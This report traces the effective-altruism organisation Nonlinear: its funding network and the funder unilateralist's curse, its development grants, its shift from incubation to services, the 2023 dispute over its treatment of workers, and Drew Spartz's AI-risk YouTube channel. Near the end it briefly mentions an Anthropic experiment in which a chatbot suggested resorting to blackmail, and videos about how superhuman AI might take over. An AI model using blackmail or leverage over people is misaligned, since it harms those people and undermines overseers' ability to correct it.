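A commenter asked what would stop a seriously risky project from finding support in the Network after a careful funder had rejected it. Claire Zabel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, raised the same concern on Facebook. In her experience, a substantial fraction of the longtermist proposals that funders rejected looked actively harmful rather than just poor value for money.

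The unilateralist's curse applies to funders as well as founders. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and they all judge independently. The chance that at least one of n funders approves it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 79% for 30 funders and 92% for 50. The real figures would be lower, since funders tend to agree and few would study every application. Having more funders also helps good projects. By the same arithmetic, a project with a 20% chance of approval from each funder has a 67% chance of approval from at least one of five.

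Woods replied that the donors were already giving money away, so the Network only gave them better options, and that the Long-Term Future Fund's staff could also miss risks. Woods added that Nonlinear would probably set up channels where funders could warn each other about applications. If someone did fund a bad idea, Woods expected people on the forum to criticize it harshly.

The last of these is weak, because criticism on the forum would often come after a project had been funded, and small projects might attract none. Warnings between funders are more promising, but other commenters saw problems with them. Negative feedback is often about the applicant personally, and it could easily leak if dozens of funders read it. One commenter also pointed out that grantmakers stop evaluating a project once it is clearly not worth funding, often before they have looked closely enough to tell others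 that it is harmful. This commenter suggested having three randomly chosen funders screen proposals first. Another wanted a trusted third party to keep a record of rejections that cautious funders could consult.

Woods argued more broadly that AI safety projects are hard to judge. She compared them to startups. Even Y Combinator, a leading startup investor, loses money on most of its investments, but it eventually finds out which companies made money. AI safety funders may never learn whether a project helped. Woods concluded that a few expert funders would miss many good projects, and that people with different backgrounds would notice different ones. Her argument is persuasive about missed opportunities, but the same uncertainty makes it harder for a part-time donor to recognise a harmful project.

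Some participants distrusted the warning. One thought people had used the warning to concentrate funding in Open Philanthropy and groups close to it, and considered this dangerous because Open Philanthropy had supported the AI company OpenAI.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, doubted that many good projects lacked funding. He thought existing funders already rejected few projects except those they considered harmful or unlikely to achieve much, and he asked for counterexamples. Woods replied that the most common case was a project that got only part of the money it needed. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, added that some projects the fund would have supported a year earlier now fell below its bar, even though he was confident they would do good.

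The Long-Term Future Fund's figures support Larsen. In April 2023, Bergal (2023) explained that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Under the new bar, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. Applications had also risen, from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. So there were probably projects that new donors could usefully support, although this doesn't show that the Network's donors would pick them out from the harmful ones.

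There is little evidence about what happened. A summary of Woods's talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, describes the first round as successful but doesn't give the number of applications or grants, or the amount of money. Nonlinear planned further rounds with matched donations and quadratic funding, a matching formula that favours projects with many small donors over projects with one large donor.

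### Development grants for AI safety workers

Nonlinear was still using the Network's application process in March 2024, when it invited people working in AI safety to apply for a personal or professional development budget. *Funding opportunity for personal/professional development for those working in AI safety* (atury and Billingsley, 2024) publicised the offer on 25 March, four days before the deadline, and named Nonlinear as the funder. Applicants could ask for coaching, therapy, tutors, classes, books, workshops or related software.

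Nonlinear had earlier tried something similar with the Nonlinear Support Fund, which gave productivity grants to AI safety workers whose employers didn't already pay for the services they wanted. Nonlinear funded eligible applicants in the order they applied, so it did not have to judge whose work mattered most. The fund would pay for a consultant to advise someone on how to work better, but not for a contractor to do the work for them.

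It is unclear how much the 2024 offer paid out. Nonlinear Inc's tax return for that year shows only one grant, to a university. Donors in the Network may have paid applicants directly, Nonlinear may have recorded the payments as another kind of expense, or there may have been very few payments.

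## Why did Nonlinear change course?

Nonlinear never seems to have announced a move from incubating charities to providing services. In her LessWrong posts as KatWoods between August 2022 and September 2025, Woods announced the emergency fund and the Network but didn't mention giving up incubation. The closest thing to an explanation is a short exchange on the EA Forum in September 2023. Otherwise, there are only the reasons Nonlinear gave for individual projects and explanations based solely on timing.

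### The September 2023 exchange

A forum user who had found nothing on Nonlinear's website about the AI safety fund announced in 2021 asked whether it had made any grants or seeded any new organisations. Drew Spartz, Emerson's brother and a Nonlinear employee, replied that the Nonlinear Fund had changed its name to Nonlinear. He linked to a basic list of projects that Woods had made and said he was working on a more complete one.

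The list seemed to be mostly assorted projects to support effective altruism, so the user asked whether the former AI safety fund still focused on AI safety. Spartz answered that Nonlinear had "gone back and forth" between AI safety and existential risk more generally. It had dropped "fund" from its name because it wanted to launch projects as well as fund them, and he gave the Nonlinear Library as an example.

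This explains the name well enough, but Nonlinear already wanted to launch projects in 2021, when in-house incubation was one of the four tools in its announcement. Nonlinear changed how much of its work it did itself.

The "back and forth" also matches what Nonlinear published. In March 2021 it presented itself as an AI safety organisation. In the 2022 pitch on its donation page, it began with the shortage of people making AI safe, then set a goal for longtermism as a whole. In April 2023, the Network was only for AI safety projects. Emerson Spartz calls Nonlinear "an x-risk incubator" in his undated forum profile.

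However, Drew Spartz was talking about causes, while the move from incubation to services was a change of method. An organisation can specialise in AI safety as an incubator or cover every existential risk in a podcast. He did not explain when or why the focus moved, or why the requests for proposals and most of the planned charities never appeared. He joined full time only in April 2022, after Nonlinear had launched the Library and advertised for people to found a hiring agency.

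He also did not directly answer the question about grants. He could have said yes, because Nonlinear had already given the agency a little seed money and made emergency grants.

The same user asked about Nonlinear's legal status. Nonlinear had been a project of Spartz Philanthropies, which lost its tax exemption in 2021 after three years without the required filings. Drew Spartz replied that Emerson had set up Spartz Philanthropies in 2018 but it had been inactive. He said Nonlinear had planned to use it, but the tax authorities had overlooked a filing extension and an appeal was taking too long. Rethink Charity sponsored Nonlinear in the meantime, and Drew eventually set up Nonlinear Inc. By his account, the new entity was a solution to a paperwork problem, so it is not evidence of a new strategy.

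### Three explanations and their dates

Three other developments might have pushed Nonlinear towards services. The dates limit what each can explain.

| Possible reason | When it began | What Nonlinear had already started | What the reason could help explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for "passive impact" | October 2021 at the latest | The original plan for grants, requests for proposals and incubation | The Library and EA Houses |
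| Less EA funding | November 2022 | The Library, bounties, EA Houses and Superlinear | Emergency grants and the Network |
| Growing interest in AI safety | Around the start of 2023 | The Library, bounties, EA Houses, Superlinear and emergency grants | The Network and the 2024 development grants |

In October 2021, Nonlinear gave **passive impact** as a reason for the Library. *Doing good easier*, an EA Forum post, defines passive impact as actions or projects that keep making the world better "without much further effort". In one of its examples, a careers adviser persuades someone to work for an effective animal charity rather than a local cat shelter. The adviser can stop after the first session, and the person they advised will keep doing good.

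The idea of passive impact suits the Library and EA Houses, which needed little upkeep, but not the emergency fund, where staff had to assess urgent applications. It is also a poor reason to give up incubation, because an incubator has passive impact too if the founders it supports carry on without it. Nonlinear apparently saw no conflict between passive impact and incubation, since it advertised for people to found a hiring agency soon after it launched the Library.

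Temperament may matter more. One commenter on *Doing good easier* wrote that passive impact suits people who like projects while they are small and new but struggle to stay interested in the same thing for years. A founder like that might end up with a string of small services. The commenter also warned that automated projects tend to decay unless somebody maintains them, so the effort saved may be smaller than it looks.

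FTX's collapse in November 2022 reduced funding and led directly to the emergency fund, which Woods announced on 13 November. It also made the Network more useful, because applicants who had lost one source of money needed to find others. The collapse came too late to explain the first services or the end of the hiring agency, whose founders had already left.

The collapse also undermined the case for incubation, which depended on longtermism having money to spare. Once money was short, new charities would have to compete with existing ones for it. Matching existing projects with donors then made more sense than creating more projects that needed them. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have given this reason, but it is probably the best explanation for why the emergency fund and the Network came next, rather than another attempt at incubation.

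There is less evidence that Nonlinear itself was short of money at that point. In November 2022 a commenter asked whether Emerson Spartz's cryptocurrency investments had suffered. Drew Spartz replied that they had but, as far as he knew, Emerson had no plans to slow down his donations, which came to six figures a year. Nonlinear Inc's revenue rose in 2023 and fell only in 2024.

**Interest in AI safety.** Growing public interest in AI may have encouraged Nonlinear to return to AI safety, its original stated cause in 2021. Interest grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Nonlinear's next major service was the Network. But Woods was already writing about AI safety before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 she co-wrote a post on why researchers might be closer to solving alignment than it seemed, and in October she published a list of courses on technical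 AI safety. Drew Spartz did not mention growing public interest when he described the changes of focus.

### The 2023 dispute

In early September 2023, Ben Pace published a post about Nonlinear's treatment of two former workers, who had lived and travelled with the founders. Pace worked for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and had spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. He cautioned that he had mostly looked for negative information.

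According to a later summary by the blogger Ozy Brennan, Pace alleged that both workers were more financially, socially and legally dependent on their bosses than staff at comparable organisations. He also alleged that they came away hurt and financially worse off, and had good reason to fear retaliation.

Nonlinear rejected this account. Woods posted a short update on 7 September, and Emerson Spartz asked Pace to add a note that Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of his claims. On 12 December, Woods published a reply of more than 70,000 words, with screenshots and interview transcripts as evidence. Nonlinear maintained that the workers had knowingly accepted a pay package of $1,000 a month plus room, board and expenses.

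Brennan found that Pace had made at least three factual errors and that Woods had systematically misrepresented what Pace and one of the workers had written, often by putting quotation marks around her own paraphrases. According to Brennan, the two sides agreed on the general outline of events and mainly disagreed about whether those events were bad. Brennan thought the founders had too much control over the workers' lives because the workers were also their friends, housemates and mentees. Woods had written that people who wanted clear boundaries should not have joined a "tiny nomadic startup with a tiny budget".

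The dispute also involved the incubator, because one of the workers had been starting an organisation with Nonlinear's help. Pace wrote that nobody else had gone through the programme. Woods told Brennan that five people had, including the three founders of the hiring agency, and Brennan concluded that Pace was mistaken.

The worker left in mid-2022, and the two sides gave different reasons. According to Pace, the worker had expected financial independence but learned that Nonlinear would keep the project's money in its own bank account. Nonlinear told Pace that it had raised $250,000 for the project, and that the worker wanted total control of the new organisation instead of the 95% they had discussed. On either account, the incubator lost the founder of a funded project several months before FTX collapsed, so a shortage of money was not its only problem.

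Nonlinear also told Pace that bringing workers into a travelling household had gone poorly and that it would not try it again. This is a stated reason for giving up one way of working with founders, but it would not have stopped Nonlinear from helping founders who lived elsewhere.

Pace also warned donors that if he gave Nonlinear a grant, he thought there was more than a 20% chance it would spend the money on something other than what it had told him. He based this on his impression from interviews and did not describe a case of misspent money. Brennan pointed out that Woods had answered part of this passage as if one of the workers had written it, and so never addressed Pace's own view.

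A loss of trust could have seriously damaged an organisation that handled other people's donations. The Network was less exposed to this risk because its funders did not have to send their money through Nonlinear.

The dispute cannot explain why Nonlinear began offering services, because the Library was almost two years old and the Network nearly five months old when Pace published his post. It is less clear whether the dispute affected what came later. The Library continued for another year, and Nonlinear offered development grants in March 2024. Revenue fell sharply that year, perhaps because some donors lost confidence, but a small charity's income can also fall because it has no large grant that year. Nobody seems to have publicly linked the dispute to Nonlinear's later changes, and Nonlinear gave a different reason for closing the Library. Its leadership stayed the same on paper, as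 the three officers on its 2024 tax return also appear on the 2022 return, according to Grantable.

### From 2024 to 2026

Nonlinear's public activity appears to have shrunk after the Library closed in September 2024. In August 2025 Woods wrote on LessWrong about common mistakes in starting EA organisations and about whether to start a for-profit AI safety organisation. She was still advising founders, but now through articles. Her other LessWrong posts that year were on subjects such as alcohol, meat and how to use ChatGPT for research. No new Nonlinear programme appeared in any of the titles.

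Nonlinear Inc's tax filings contain two descriptions of its purpose. The main one still describes an incubator but ends with a commitment to promote solutions through "entrepreneurship, education, and public engagement".

The other description, which Grantable shows next to the 2024 grant to Niagara University, is about raising public awareness and turning complex research into practical knowledge, using methods that include "original content, public programming, and strategic outreach". It doesn't mention entrepreneurs, and neither description mentions AI.

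The second description could reflect a newer strategy, but its date doesn't prove this. According to Grantable, the tax authorities received the returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on 13 May 2025, so Nonlinear Inc could have written both descriptions at about the same time. The interest in communication was not new, since the 2021 announcement listed advocacy as a tool and advertised for a video editor.

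Drew Spartz's YouTube channel about AI risk, Species, had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). He said one video, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail, flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, the video reached 10 million views. Emerson's company Dose had used the same approach when it tested headlines. More recently, Drew had moved from covering industry news to telling stories about how superhuman AI might take over.

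It is unclear whether Species is a Nonlinear project. The Inquirer described it as Drew's own channel and did not mention Nonlinear. The evidence for a connection is indirect. Nonlinear Inc's full-time president is Andrew Spartz, probably the same person, and "original content" would fairly describe YouTube videos. But someone can run a charity and a channel separately, so Nonlinear should not get credit for the channel's audience without better evidence.

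The channel did well in a September 2025 comparison by Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. Abramovitch estimated how much viewing time each channel produced per dollar, after adjusting for quality:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, and Qm is how closely that message matches the evaluator's values. Drew said he spent $100,000 on the videos, and Abramovitch added another $100,000 for about a year of his time. If that was one continuous year, he started around the time the Library closed.

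Species was among the most cost-effective channels, partly because Abramovitch subtracted a channel's income from its costs. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying to promote existing videos would buy about eight minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality.

These figures depend heavily on personal judgement, especially about the three quality factors. One creator also disputed some of the data, commenting that Abramovitch had used the wrong costs and viewing figures for their short videos and that their score should have been 389 instead of 18. The figures for Species were probably more reliable, because Drew had supplied his raw viewing data. Abramovitch measured viewing time but not whether viewers went on to do anything about AI risk.
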